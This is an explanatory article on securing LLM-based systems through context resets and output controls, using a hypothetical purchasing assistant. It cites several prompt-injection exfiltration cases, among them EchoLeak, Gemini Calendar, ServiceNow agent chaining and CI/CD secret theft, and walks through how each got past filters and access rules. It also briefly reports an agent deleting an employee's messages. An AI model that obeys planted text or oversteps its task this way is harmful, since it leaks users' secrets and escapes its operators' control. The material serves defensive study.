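# AI systems with resettable context and controlled outputs: security risks and design choices

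## What a reset and an output control are

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Businesses build these models into larger systems that read confidential files, answer email and place orders. The software around the model determines how long the model's working material stays available and what the system may send out, and much of the system's security depends on both. A *reset* discards the working material, so that the model's next use starts without it. An *output control* is a rule outside the model that limits what it may send, to whom, in what form or how much. A researcher at Xerox worked out a version of both ideas in the early 1970s, before language models existed. Engineers still disagree about how much protection resets and output controls give when a system reads one party's secrets together with another party's text.

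### One call to a model

A model consists of numerical weights arranged in layers. Training sets the weights, which don't change during ordinary use, called inference. As Rescorla (2026) describes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the input passes through the first layer, the result passes through the next, and so on until the model produces an output. One request and its response make up a *call*.

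On each call, a model works only from its weights and its *context*, which is all the text and data it receives for that call. The context usually includes the operator's instructions, some documents, the earlier turns of the conversation and the current question. Its maximum size is called the context window and is measured in tokens (short chunks of text, often a word or part of one).

The *harness*, which Rescorla calls the agent wrapper, is the software that assembles the context. It sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, which are functions the harness can run, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. The model cannot run these tools itself and can only produce specially structured text that names one. The harness detects that text, runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, often without notifying the user. This loop continues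 until the model produces an ordinary reply. In Rescorla's example, a user asks for a meeting with Alice and Bob, and the system looks up their free hours with one tool and creates the invitation with another. Every effect on the outside world therefore passes through the harness, which is ordinary code that engineers can inspect and restrict.

### Why a chat seems to remember

The model doesn't need to retain anything for this loop to work. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developer guide to the interface through which programs call the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning that it keeps no information from one call to the next. The developer's program therefore sends the full conversation every time. When a user asks a follow-up question, the request includes the original question, the original answer and the follow-up. The guide adds that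 the earlier answers need not have come from Claude, since a developer can write them. During a call, the model treats the transcript as the record of the conversation, even if a developer wrote parts of it. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an engineer's guide on the website martinfowler.com, similarly describes a chat as one growing document that the user and the model take turns adding to.

A reset throws that document away. The next call starts without the old instructions, files, replies and tool results, so the model cannot repeat a price it read an hour earlier unless the new input contains it. The reset does not change the model's weights. Copies elsewhere may outlast the reset. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, and some products have persistent memory, which puts stored user information back into later contexts.

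### The purchasing assistant and its output controls

Suppose a manufacturer wants to buy pumps and invites suppliers A, B and C to bid. Each sends a confidential document with prices, delivery dates and terms. A purchasing assistant built on a language model reads the bids and the company's incoming email, where suppliers answer questions and amend their offers. It then recommends which bid to accept. Its harness has tools for opening the bids, searching the mailbox and sending mail. A human buyer reads the recommendation.

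The tightest control on such a system is a fixed set of answers. For example, the harness might accept "A", "B" or "C" and reject everything else. Anthropic's guide contains a small program that asks the model a multiple-choice question, trims the reply and raises an error if the result isn't one of the three permitted letters. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) use the same control for two people who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. The model receives both sums, and the only approved outputs are "first" and "second". A fixed set of answers puts a calculable limit on how much information each output can reveal. A choice among *n* answers carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so one of three letters carries less than 1.6 bits, however much the model has read.

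A schema is a looser control that prescribes the fields of an answer and the type of each, for example a supplier, a total price and a short reason. Within a schema the developer can restrict a field to listed values, though Anthropic's guide mentions that the capitalisation may vary. With three permitted letters, this doubles the possible answers from three to six, so a careful harness would convert the letter to a capital before passing it on. A free-text field, such as the short reason, can hold anything that fits.

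A filter examines a finished output and blocks or edits it. The purchasing assistant's filter might stop any outgoing message that contains a rival's price. Rescorla notes that a filter may be an AI model, separate from the model it checks, and that free-form text is much harder to check against a policy than output in a fixed format.

Other controls restrict where output goes or how much is sent, rather than its wording. A list of allowed recipients might let the harness send mail only to the purchasing department, or a firewall might allow connections only to approved internet domains. *Agentic AI and Security* points to a ready-made configuration from Anthropic that includes such a firewall. A volume limit caps the length of an answer or the number of messages. One of Anthropic's examples, for an older model, sets the maximum length to a single token.

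An instruction to the model to answer with one letter is different because it is part of the context, and the model may fail to follow it. Anthropic's guide warns that such an instruction does not guarantee how a response starts, and tells developers to check the text in their own code.

### Four parties who may cause a leak

Rescorla describes AI deployments as systems of many mutually suspicious parties. Four of them matter for the purchasing assistant.

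An outsider may plant text in the assistant's context. Here, that outsider could be any stranger with the company's email address or a supplier whose bid the assistant has to read.

Another customer may be the cause if many companies use the same assistant and its operator fails to keep them separate. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), an analysis for the security firm NCC Group, considers a model that can read several users' financial records at once. An attacker might induce it to return records that the ordinary user interface would block. The analysis also covers systems in which one customer's material influences the responses another receives.

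The provider that runs the model, or an intermediary that carries the traffic, sees the bids because it has to process them. Rescorla lists three ways this data can get out: the provider misuses it, someone breaches the provider's systems, or the law compels disclosure. In litigation with the New York Times, for example, a court ordered OpenAI to disclose more than 20 million chat logs. A reset in the customer's own harness does not help, because the provider has already received the context.

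Finally, the system may exceed its task with no attacker involved. Rescorla mentions an AI agent that began deleting all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on safety and alignment. A purchasing assistant told to get a better delivery date might quote A's terms to B as a bargaining move, which a human buyer would know is improper. nccdavid advises treating the language model itself as a potential attacker and denying it anything one would not give an attacker, which is a severe rule for an assistant whose whole job is to read confidential bids.

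### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

The outsider's method is called *prompt injection*, in which the model wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction and follows it. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), a day after Riley Goodside published some examples. Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate an English sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the request and give a taunt as the translation, and the model produced the taunt. It did so again when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks.

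Willison modelled the name "prompt injection" on SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent that by passing the command and the data to the database separately, and Willison at first hoped for a similar fix for language models. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current designs. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A database engine distinguishes commands from data, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so it has no boundary between them to enforce. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix. Jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into producing content that its maker forbids, is a separate problem,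 since in prompt injection the user is normally the victim.

How much damage an injection can do depends on what else the system can reach. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, singles out a combination of three capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally

If a system has all three, an attacker can plant text that makes it fetch the data and send it out, which security engineers call *exfiltration*. The purchasing assistant has all three: the bids, the incoming email and a tool for sending mail. Removing the mail tool may not be enough, because data can leave in less obvious ways. For example, a request to load an image from a website can carry stolen data in the image's address. Willison reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all of the cases he had collected, usually by locking down the route by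 which data left. That approach tightens an output control but leaves the model as susceptible to planted text as before.

The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*. Meta also counts forced actions and system disruption among the harms of prompt injection, and its Agents Rule of Two, which Willison recommends, widens the third element to include changing the state of a system. Under that rule, an agent may combine at most two of the three properties within one session. If a task needs all three and cannot move to a new session with a fresh context window, the agent needs supervision, for instance by a person who approves its actions. After a reset, the agent may exchange one property for another.

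### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could use somebody else's program on private data and be sure that the program would not pass the data to its owner. He first observed that a confined program "must be memoryless", because otherwise it could store the data and hand it over when its owner called it. The same reasoning supports resetting an AI system's context.

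Forbidding the program to call any other program would complete the confinement, but Lampson considered that impractical. His weaker rule lets a confined program call others if the customer trusts them or they are also confined. He sorted the remaining leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are files and similar places that the program can write to and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels carry information by design. His example is the bill for the service, which the service's owner has to receive and in which the program can encode data. Suitably restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it is much harder. *Covert channels* are paths not intended for communication. For example, a program can vary its load on the machine, and another program can read the signal by measuring how fast the machine runs.

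Lampson's full remedy was to let the customer determine everything that enters the legitimate and covert channels, and to have the operating system enforce those choices, slowing the program down if necessary. He granted that this might take a lot of resources. If the customer could tolerate some leakage, a less demanding option was to limit the capacity of the covert channels.

The purchasing assistant fits this scheme well. Its recommendation is a legitimate channel, and the time it takes to answer is a covert one. Lampson worried about a program whose owner wanted the data, whereas the maker of a language model may have no interest in pump prices. But text planted in the assistant's context can make it try to leak them for as long as the text stays there.

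Lampson also named a second way a service can injure its customer, which is by not performing as advertised. Security engineers call the two concerns confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality fails if supplier B learns A's price, and integrity fails if B hides an instruction to recommend B in its bid and the assistant follows it. David C describes the same trick in recruitment, with hidden text in a candidate's CV. A harness that accepts only "A", "B" or "C" makes it very hard to send A's price in one answer, but it does not block the rigged recommendation, because "B" is a valid answer. A reset does not help either if the assistant then reads the same bid again. Lampson found it somewhat reassuring that wrong outputs leave the customer with evidence, while a leak generally leaves none. That is less reassuring here, because B's bid may well look reasonable to a buyer who has not read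 the other two.

### Four views on protection

Engineers who *erase and bound* confine the computation so that its private inputs can't escape. The strictest designs discard the context after each use and permit only a handful of outputs. Shumailov and colleagues take this approach, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a more recent version that runs models inside hardware that shields them from the machine's operator. Engineers who *inspect and filter* use detectors to catch planted instructions in the model's input and secrets in its output. Those who *separate by design*, which is close to what David C recommends, use ordinary code to keep untrusted text away from private data and powerful tools, based on labels on the data or fixed permissions. Those who *limit access and isolate* assume, as Rescorla does, that the model will misbehave at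 some point, so they give it few permissions and run it in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files, processes and networks.

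## How information leaves a deployed AI system

Engineers of all four views largely agree on how a leak happens but disagree about where to stop it. First, private data enters the model's context. Then something, often text planted by an outsider, causes the model to use that data in a way the data's owner would not want. The harness allows the resulting action or displays the resulting reply, and the data reaches a place where an outsider can read it.

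Suppose supplier B sends the purchasing assistant an email about delivery dates with a hidden instruction in it. The email has no effect until the buyer asks for a comparison of the bids. The harness then searches the mailbox and puts B's email into the same context as supplier A's prices. The model follows the instruction and requests a message to B that contains those prices. The harness sends it because it checks only whether the assistant may send mail. B gets the prices without breaking into anything, because the assistant had permission to read the bids, read the email and write to suppliers.

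Blocking any one of these steps would stop this leak. The exit is hard to block permanently because an office product has many places that an outsider can read. In 2025 and 2026, researchers got data out of several commercial products, each time by a different route. In most of these cases, they demonstrated that an attack would work and told the vendor before publishing. There is much less evidence of attackers doing the same to real victims.

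### An image address in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. To answer a question, it searches the user's email and files and puts relevant material into its context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let a single email from a stranger make Copilot leak data from that context. Reddy and Gujral (2025) trace the attack step by step in *EchoLeak*. Microsoft had defences at several stages, and each failed.

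A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions, but it missed this email because the researchers had worded it as an ordinary business request to the human recipient. When the user later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files, and the planted text directed Copilot to put sensitive details into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's output filter removed external links, but it recognised only the usual link notation and let an alternative notation through.

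The user would still have had to click, so the researchers put the data in the address of an image, which the program displaying the answer loads automatically. Microsoft had one more barrier, a content security policy, which lists the domains from which the program may load material. The attacker's domain was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request was, and it passed the data on.

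The user would have noticed very little, because the email told Copilot not to mention it and the leak looked like a broken image. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* calls the attack "zero-click", and the user doesn't have to click anything, but they do have to ask Copilot something that makes it retrieve the email. According to *EchoLeak*, the attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, retrieved files and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. Keeping less in the context would have reduced what the attack could expose.

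Nobody has identified a victim of EchoLeak. Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw before it affected customers (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). In the flaw's public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Three days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed its exploitation as "none". Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default settings had put most organisations at risk, but that he knew of no evidence that anyone had targeted them. Microsoft runs the service and is best placed to look for traces of an attack, so outsiders depend heavily on its word. Reddy and Gujral present EchoLeak as the first prompt injection to cause concrete data theft from a production system. This is a slight overstatement, because the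 researchers showed that data could leave a live product, but nobody is known to have stolen any.

Microsoft tried a fix in April 2025 and then found further problems. It repaired the flaw on its own servers in May, and customers did not have to do anything. Gruss told Goldman that five months was very long for such a repair. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content.

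Data could also leave by other routes. In January 2026 the security firm Varonis described Reprompt, an attack that could take data out of Microsoft Copilot after a single click. In June 2026 Microsoft published an advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, about another flaw that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information from Microsoft 365 Copilot over a network. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes how planted text could make Google's AI assistant, Gemini, send a user's saved details and location to an outside address through its web-browsing tool. Google's defences against leaks through images did not cover that tool, but Google has since closed the route. In April 2026 Google wrote that prompt injection of this kind is not a technical problem that can be solved once and then left alone.

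### A calendar event and a support ticket

An assistant can leak data without sending it to an outside server, by copying it into a record that the attacker is already allowed to open.

In January 2026 the security firm Miggo disclosed a flaw of this kind in Gemini's connection to Google Calendar. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes the attack. An attacker sends the target an invitation with an instruction in its description. The instruction has no effect until the target asks Gemini about their schedule and Gemini reads the invitation with the rest of the calendar. Gemini then summarises the target's private meetings, writes the summary into a new calendar event and gives the target a harmless answer. Miggo told The Hacker News that the attacker could see the new event in many companies' configurations.

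A list of approved web domains would not have stopped this attack, because no data went to an outside website. The attack also didn't need an unusual tool, since calendar assistants normally create events. Miggo pointed out that the planted text would have been plausible as a request from the user, and concluded that simple filters for suspicious patterns are inadequate. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it. Neither outlet reports any victims.

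ServiceNow, whose software companies use to run help desks and other internal services, responded differently to a similar finding. Its Now Assist product includes AI agents that can find one another and divide a task among themselves. Aaron Costello, who led security research at AppOmni, tested two of the ready-made agents, one that reads and categorises support tickets and another that can read, create and update records. He made both available only to an administrator. He then created an ordinary account that could file tickets but not read other people's, and used it to file one with an instruction in the description.

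When the administrator ran the categorising agent on that ticket, the system brought in the record-keeping agent to help carry out the planted instruction. That agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the ticket that Costello's ordinary account had filed, where the account could read them. The access rules had correctly stopped the account from opening the restricted ticket itself. But by default, Now Assist agents work with the permissions of whoever starts the task, here the administrator, not those of the person who wrote the text. In other tests, Costello got agents to make an ordinary user an administrator and to email the contents of records out of the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all of these tests.

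The attack relied on default settings. Agents that a company deploys in the same place automatically join one team and can discover one another. ServiceNow told Costello that it intended this behaviour, and it changed its documentation rather than the product, as The Hacker News (2025) also reported. Each customer therefore has to fix the problem itself. Costello recommends requiring a person to approve each use of a powerful tool and splitting the agents into small teams, though he accepts that separate teams only limit the damage. AppOmni names no victims. It also sells a product that monitors AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in publicising the danger, but ServiceNow doesn't dispute how its agents behave.

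The Hacker News quotes another security firm, Praetorian, making the general point that information can leak through any field, log, database entry or file that a model can write to, however tightly the chat window is locked down. The purchasing assistant, for example, could leak A's price by updating a delivery record that supplier B can view online.

A reset would not have removed the planted text in any of these cases, because the text was stored in the mailbox, the calendar or the ticket database. The leaks were possible because the system had access to both the planted text and the private data during the same task.

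### Coding agents in build pipelines

Many software projects have a build pipeline (also called CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery), an automated process that tests and packages the code when someone proposes a change. Some projects on GitHub, a website where developers share and discuss code, now run AI coding agents in their pipelines to sort bug reports and review proposed changes. Anyone can usually file a bug report on a public project, and the pipeline may hold credentials that let it change the code or publish a new version. The same agent may therefore read text from strangers and have access to those credentials.

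In June 2026 Microsoft's threat researchers warned about the GitHub version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to VPN Central's *Microsoft Warns Claude Code GitHub Action Could Leak CI/CD Secrets*, text in a bug report, a comment or the description of a proposed change could manipulate the agent into reading the pipeline's secrets, including the key that gives the project access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic had fixed the problem on May 5, before Microsoft's disclosure, which Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Agent Sandbox Bypass* (2026) places around June 5.

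RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, had published another finding about the same product on June 1. He showed that one malicious bug report could compromise any public project that used the product, because the agent would hand over credentials with permission to change the project's code. *AI Agent Prompt Injection in GitHub Actions* (Vazquez-Elsayed, 2026) reports that Anthropic patched this flaw within four days of its disclosure and rated its severity at 7.8 out of 10.

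The weakness was not peculiar to Anthropic. Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes research known as Comment and Control, in which the title of a single proposed change could compromise Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Coding Agent. He attributes this to three conditions that all of the agents shared:

- They took untrusted text from GitHub as model input, without cleaning it or keeping it apart from their privileges.
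- They held secrets in environment variables, which are named values that a running program can look up.
- They had access to a shell, through which they could run commands and send the secrets out.

Each of these permissions has an ordinary justification. An agent can't review a proposed change without reading it, a pipeline needs credentials to publish software, and a coding agent needs to run commands to test code. An engineer who approved the permissions one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them, even though together they make up Willison's lethal trifecta.

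The findings about Claude Code are demonstrations by researchers, and the accounts of them include no named victims. Vaughan does mention one successful real attack, a supply-chain compromise of a tool that thousands of developers use. In this kind of attack, someone tampers with software before it reaches the people who install it. A stolen publishing credential is more dangerous than most leaked documents because the harm can spread to everyone who trusts the project. Vaughan's account appears on a personal blog, so it is weaker evidence than a statement from the affected project would be.

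### Leaks without an attacker

An assistant can also disclose too much while doing a routine task for an honest user. Suppose the buyer asks the purchasing assistant to send supplier B the agreed delivery terms, and the assistant forwards a whole email thread in which a colleague quoted supplier A's price. The assistant was following the buyer's request, not a planted instruction, but it misjudged how much to include. A's confidential information has left the company even if B never reads that far down the thread.

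Information can leak without an attacker, through the same channels that attackers use. A user who asks Gemini to write a summary of the week's meetings into a new calendar event could reveal those meetings to everyone with access to the event. A detector for planted instructions would not block this, because the only instruction comes from the user. A rule about which data may go to which recipient could still help if the harness tracks where the data came from.

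Mistakes of this kind can recur. In one vendor's report, a coding assistant re-sent a file of passwords in ten sessions. The vendor has a commercial interest, and the report does not establish how common such behaviour is. Starting a new session might not help, because the file stays where it was and the assistant can read it and send it again. The purchasing assistant would have the same problem if someone had saved A's bid in a folder of documents meant for all suppliers.

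### Planted text on the public web

These cases give little idea of how often attackers plant instructions. Google tried to measure this on the public web in a study published in April 2026. It searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages, for phrases typical of prompt injections. Google's researchers used Gemini to judge the purpose of the text and whether it belonged on the page, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were innocent, because research papers and security articles quote prompt injections to explain them.

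Much of the rest had purposes other than stealing data. Some pages contained pranks, such as an invisible instruction to adopt a different tone. Other website owners advised AI systems on how to summarise the page, or tried to keep them away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Some businesses planted text telling AI assistants to promote them over their competitors. This is close to what a supplier does when it hides an instruction to recommend its own bid, so this threat to the purchasing assistant's integrity already exists outside the laboratory.

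Google found only a small number of crude attempts at data theft, and no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. It also found pages with commands meant to delete a user's files, which it thought unlikely to work. Most of the malicious examples seemed to come from individuals who were experimenting or playing pranks. *Fooling AI Agents*, a report from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, also describes prompt injections found on live websites.

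The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. Google gives no absolute count, so the increase could be from a very low base. It also counted planted text rather than successful attacks, and it searched from known phrases, which would miss unusual ones. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages that require a login. It also excludes private mailboxes, calendars and companies' internal ticket systems, where the researchers planted their text in the Copilot, Gemini Calendar and ServiceNow demonstrations.

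## First view: erase the context and limit the answer

The attacks on Copilot, Gemini Calendar and ServiceNow worked because each assistant could put private data somewhere an outsider could read it. Erasing the context and limiting the answer would remove nearly all of those places. Engineers would run the model in isolation with the private data, release one short answer in an agreed format, and delete everything else.

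A human adviser can't erase what she has read. Suppose the three pump suppliers let a consultant read every bid and name the winner. She will still remember the prices when another client asks for her advice next month, and nobody can check whether she uses them. A confidentiality agreement helps only if someone notices a breach and can prove it. A language model's weights don't change when it reads a bid, so once the harness discards the context, the model retains nothing from the bids. If the only output was the letter "B", the suppliers have revealed very little, whether or not the model is honest. This is the case for trusting a model with secrets that nobody would trust to a person. The argument fails if copies survive the erasure, or if the machine is running something other than what the suppliers agreed to.

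### A model in place of a trusted third party

Shumailov and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind call this closed setting a Trusted Capable Model Environment. It addresses an old problem in cryptography, in which several parties hold private data x₁ to xₙ and want to compute an agreed function, y = F(x₁, …, xₙ). The result should be correct, and nobody should learn more about another party's data than y reveals. If the parties all trusted the same outsider, they could give their data to that outsider, who would compute y for them.

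A model can take the outsider's place if the environment has three properties:

- Statelessness: the model cannot memorise, learn or keep anything from the data it processes.
- Explicit information flow control: the routes by which data enters and leaves are fixed in advance, and users can verify that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in force.
- A trustworthy and capable model: it can do the task to a standard that all the parties accept.

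Before either enters a sum, the two people comparing their wealth agree on a model, such as Google's open model Gemma, and the exact wording of the prompt. They also agree to limit each input to a 32-bit integer and the output to "first" or "second". The input limit improves security because an integer of that size is too small to contain a planted instruction. A pump bid is long enough to contain one, so the purchasing assistant lacks this protection.

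Shumailov and colleagues also imagine an extreme version, a chip with an open model built into it. The parties X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, put it in a cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power after each use to wipe its memory. It can output only a number from 1 to 10. They accept that this replaces one trusted third party with another, but they think it calls for a weaker kind of trust, because the chip can reveal very little, while a human intermediary has to choose to keep quiet.

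Secure multi-party computation already removes the need for a third party. Suppose two companies want to know how many customer age groups they both target, without revealing which ones. Each writes its groups as a row of ones and zeros, and together they describe the comparison as a circuit of logical operations. One company encrypts the circuit and its own row. The other obtains the keys that match its row, without revealing the row, and runs the encrypted circuit. The two then decrypt only the final count. Privacy depends on mathematical assumptions that cryptographers have studied for decades, and for a circuit this small the method probably takes less computation than running a language model. Shumailov and colleagues say the same of their own wealth example.

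Nobody can write a circuit for a question like "Which supplier's warranty terms are better for us?", because it has no agreed definition in logical operations. The parties could in principle run a whole language model as an encrypted circuit instead, but *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* cites a system that needs about five minutes per token with a fairly small model. At that speed, a 100-token answer would take more than eight hours. The alternative is a *trusted execution environment*, hardware that shields running code and data from the machine's operator. The same paper cites benchmarks in which this hardware reduced running speed by less than 7%.

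The parties accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for speed and flexibility. Shumailov and colleagues call their guarantees heuristic, and doubt that anyone can fully prove them for tasks described in ordinary language, because such a description may not correspond to any precise function F. They also note that the parties need to see the model's weights and the surrounding code to verify it, but that an attacker who has the weights can take time to prepare misleading inputs. In 2025 they found that the secure modes of two widely used NVIDIA processors, the H100 and H200, did not guarantee statelessness, so operators had to isolate the machines and switch them off and on again.

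The model may also get the answer wrong. Shumailov and colleagues generated 1,000 small random networks and asked Gemini 1.5 Flash whether a proposed colouring of each was valid, meaning that no two linked points had the same colour. It was right only 35% of the time and recognised just 14% of the valid colourings. That model is now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Their suggested remedy, which is less dated, is to have the model write code for the check and run that code with ordinary software. The model wrote correct code more often than it answered correctly. The purchasing assistant could likewise use a program to add up prices and the model to interpret the terms.

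### A test with free-text answers

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, by Vasisht Duddu and Xi He, describes a working system of this kind and shows that protected hardware alone does not stop a model from disclosing secrets in its answers. Duddu and He ran three small open models inside protected Intel and NVIDIA hardware and gave them private documents, lists and databases. Other parties then asked the models questions, which an automated method had tuned to extract names and other details that the owner had marked as sensitive. Without further defences, the models disclosed such details in response to 49% to 100% of these questions, depending on the model and the task, even though the hardware worked as intended.

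Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and had another model check each answer and rewrite it if it revealed a secret. Disclosure fell to 4% or less for hostile questions and 5% or less for indirect questions, such as those asking the model to spell out a secret. Checking an answer took 8.6 seconds and rewriting it took another 29.4, compared with two or three seconds to generate it.

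These figures may be too low. Duddu and He counted paraphrased leaks with a judge built on Qwen3-8B, the same model that inspected the answers, so the judge may have missed the same leaks as the inspector. Even 4% is significant if an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, 20 of them would have a better than even chance of extracting something. A fixed set of answers avoids this problem because the limit on what an answer can reveal doesn't depend on how well any model resists attack.

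### How much an answer can reveal

A choice among N answers can reveal at most log₂ N bits about the secret a model has read. If we group all the secrets the model might have read by the answer each would produce, we get at most N groups. From the answer, the reader learns only which group contains the real secret.

If the reader asks k questions, there are at most Nᵏ possible sequences of answers. The reader therefore learns at most log₂(Nᵏ) = k log₂ N bits, which is k times the limit for one answer. This holds even if each question depends on earlier answers, the model picks its answers partly at random, or planted text has taken complete control of the model, because the limit depends only on the number of possible sequences.

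If an answer is limited to N options, seeing it multiplies the reader's best chance of guessing the secret by at most N. For example, if supplier B has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing A's price, its chance after seeing "A", "B" or "C" is at most three in a million. This holds only if the harness counts everything B can observe. An error message is a fourth option, and the time the answer takes may carry further information. Even then, if B already knows that A's price is either $900,000 or $950,000, one bit is enough to reveal which.

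Repeated questions are more dangerous. Suppose A's price is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,000,000, only A and B are bidding, and the lower price wins. B can resubmit its bid without limit but sees only "win" or "lose". If B bids $500,000 and loses, A's price is no higher than that, and B has eliminated half the possibilities. Each further bid can halve what remains, so B finds the exact price in about 20 runs, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Every answer was correct and stayed within the one-bit limit, and B did not have to plant any text.

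The reset makes this easier. A human buyer would grow suspicious at the third or fourth revised bid, but a stateless model starts each run with no sign that B has asked before, while B still has notes from the earlier runs.

The harness therefore needs a query budget, a limit on how many answers it will release about the same secret, and it must keep the count outside the model. With a budget of three runs, B could narrow the million prices only to about 125,000. The budget should apply to each secret rather than each user account, since B could bid through a subsidiary or share answers with C. The count must persist through every reset, though it doesn't need to contain any part of a bid. It also needs protection, because anyone who can set it back to zero can allow more queries. For a tender, a simpler rule is to close the bidding and then run the comparison once.

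### What forgetting is worth to an inventor

Besides preventing harm, erasure appeals to economists because a party that can forget may be able to make deals that are otherwise impossible. Kenneth Arrow described the underlying problem in 1962. A buyer won't pay for an idea without knowing what it is, but once the inventor has explained it, the buyer has it and no longer needs to pay.

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game. Suppose supplier A has invented a pump seal that would be worth $1 million if the manufacturer invested in it, but only $400,000 if A developed it alone. If A reveals the design, the manufacturer can pay a price P and keep $1 million minus P, or copy the design and keep it all. At any price above zero, the manufacturer does better by copying. Revealing half the design doesn't help, because the manufacturer can copy that half and leave A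 with the value of the rest. A foresees this and reveals nothing, so A ends up with $400,000, the manufacturer gets nothing, and they miss out on the $600,000 they could have gained together.

The proposed solution is to let two AI agents negotiate inside a trusted execution environment:

1. Both sides agree to delegate. If either refuses, they are back where they started.
2. The manufacturer gives its agent a maximum budget, and A gives its own agent the design.
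3. A's agent shows the design to the manufacturer's agent, and the two bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the environment releases the design to the manufacturer and the payment to A. If either declines, it deletes the session and neither side receives a transcript.

The manufacturer can no longer copy the design without paying, because it receives the design only when it pays. A's agent now has every reason to show the whole design, since A loses nothing if the talks fail and gets a higher price if they succeed. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the extra gain of $600,000 equally, so the price is $700,000 and each side ends up $300,000 better off than it would have been without a deal. They prove that full disclosure is the only equilibrium of this game if the agents serve their owners faithfully and the hardware is secure enough for a secret of that value.

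The agents don't have to be perfect. The budget caps the loss if the manufacturer's agent sometimes offers too much, and A's agent rejects offers that are too low. In one worked case, the cap let the buyer profit even with errors 50% larger than it could have tolerated without the cap.

Under this arrangement, the manufacturer still learns when talks fail, and even a very small amount of information can be very valuable. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Just learning that a controlled nuclear chain reaction had worked would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends. That message is a single bit, so the log₂ N limit would not have reflected its importance.

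### Forgetting as a commitment

In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) extend the idea to other dealings. They work out which games would change if people could take a pill that erases chosen memories, and others could see them take it. In one example, which they credit to Wei Dai, a shopkeeper meets the same customer on two days. The customer values the product at the same amount on both days, and the shopkeeper considers every amount between $0 and $1 equally likely.

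A shopkeeper with a good memory will raise the price for anyone who bought on the first day, and customers who expect this hold back. In equilibrium, the first-day price is 30 cents, and only customers who value the product at 60 cents or more buy it. They make up 40% of customers, and they pay 60 cents on the second day. Another 30% wait and pay 30 cents on the second day. The shopkeeper takes in an average of 0.4 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 45 cents per customer. A shopkeeper who chooses to take the pill charges 50 cents on both days. Half the customers now buy twice, because he can't use their first purchase to raise the price. His average rises to 50 cents per customer, even though the information he gives up is accurate.

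The manufacturer may be in a similar position with its suppliers. If A expects the purchasing assistant to use this year's lowest price against it next year, A has a reason not to offer its lowest price. Suppliers might make better bids if they could rely on the assistant to forget the losing ones. Schlegel and Sun argue that the forgetting could affect bids only if suppliers saw it happen or had proof of it. Because a program could keep a hidden copy, Schlegel and Sun also discuss trusted execution environments.

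Deliberate forgetting can make an agent's best strategy hard to compute. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical system that looks for blood donors. People might tell it about their health only if it deletes what it learns about those it turns down. The system then has to make later decisions without knowing what it found earlier, and finding its best strategy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. In the paper's tests on 61 problems, a standard commercial solver failed on all but tiny ones. Faster methods found good strategies, but without a guarantee that they were the best.

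### Whether an agent can tell that it is safe to talk

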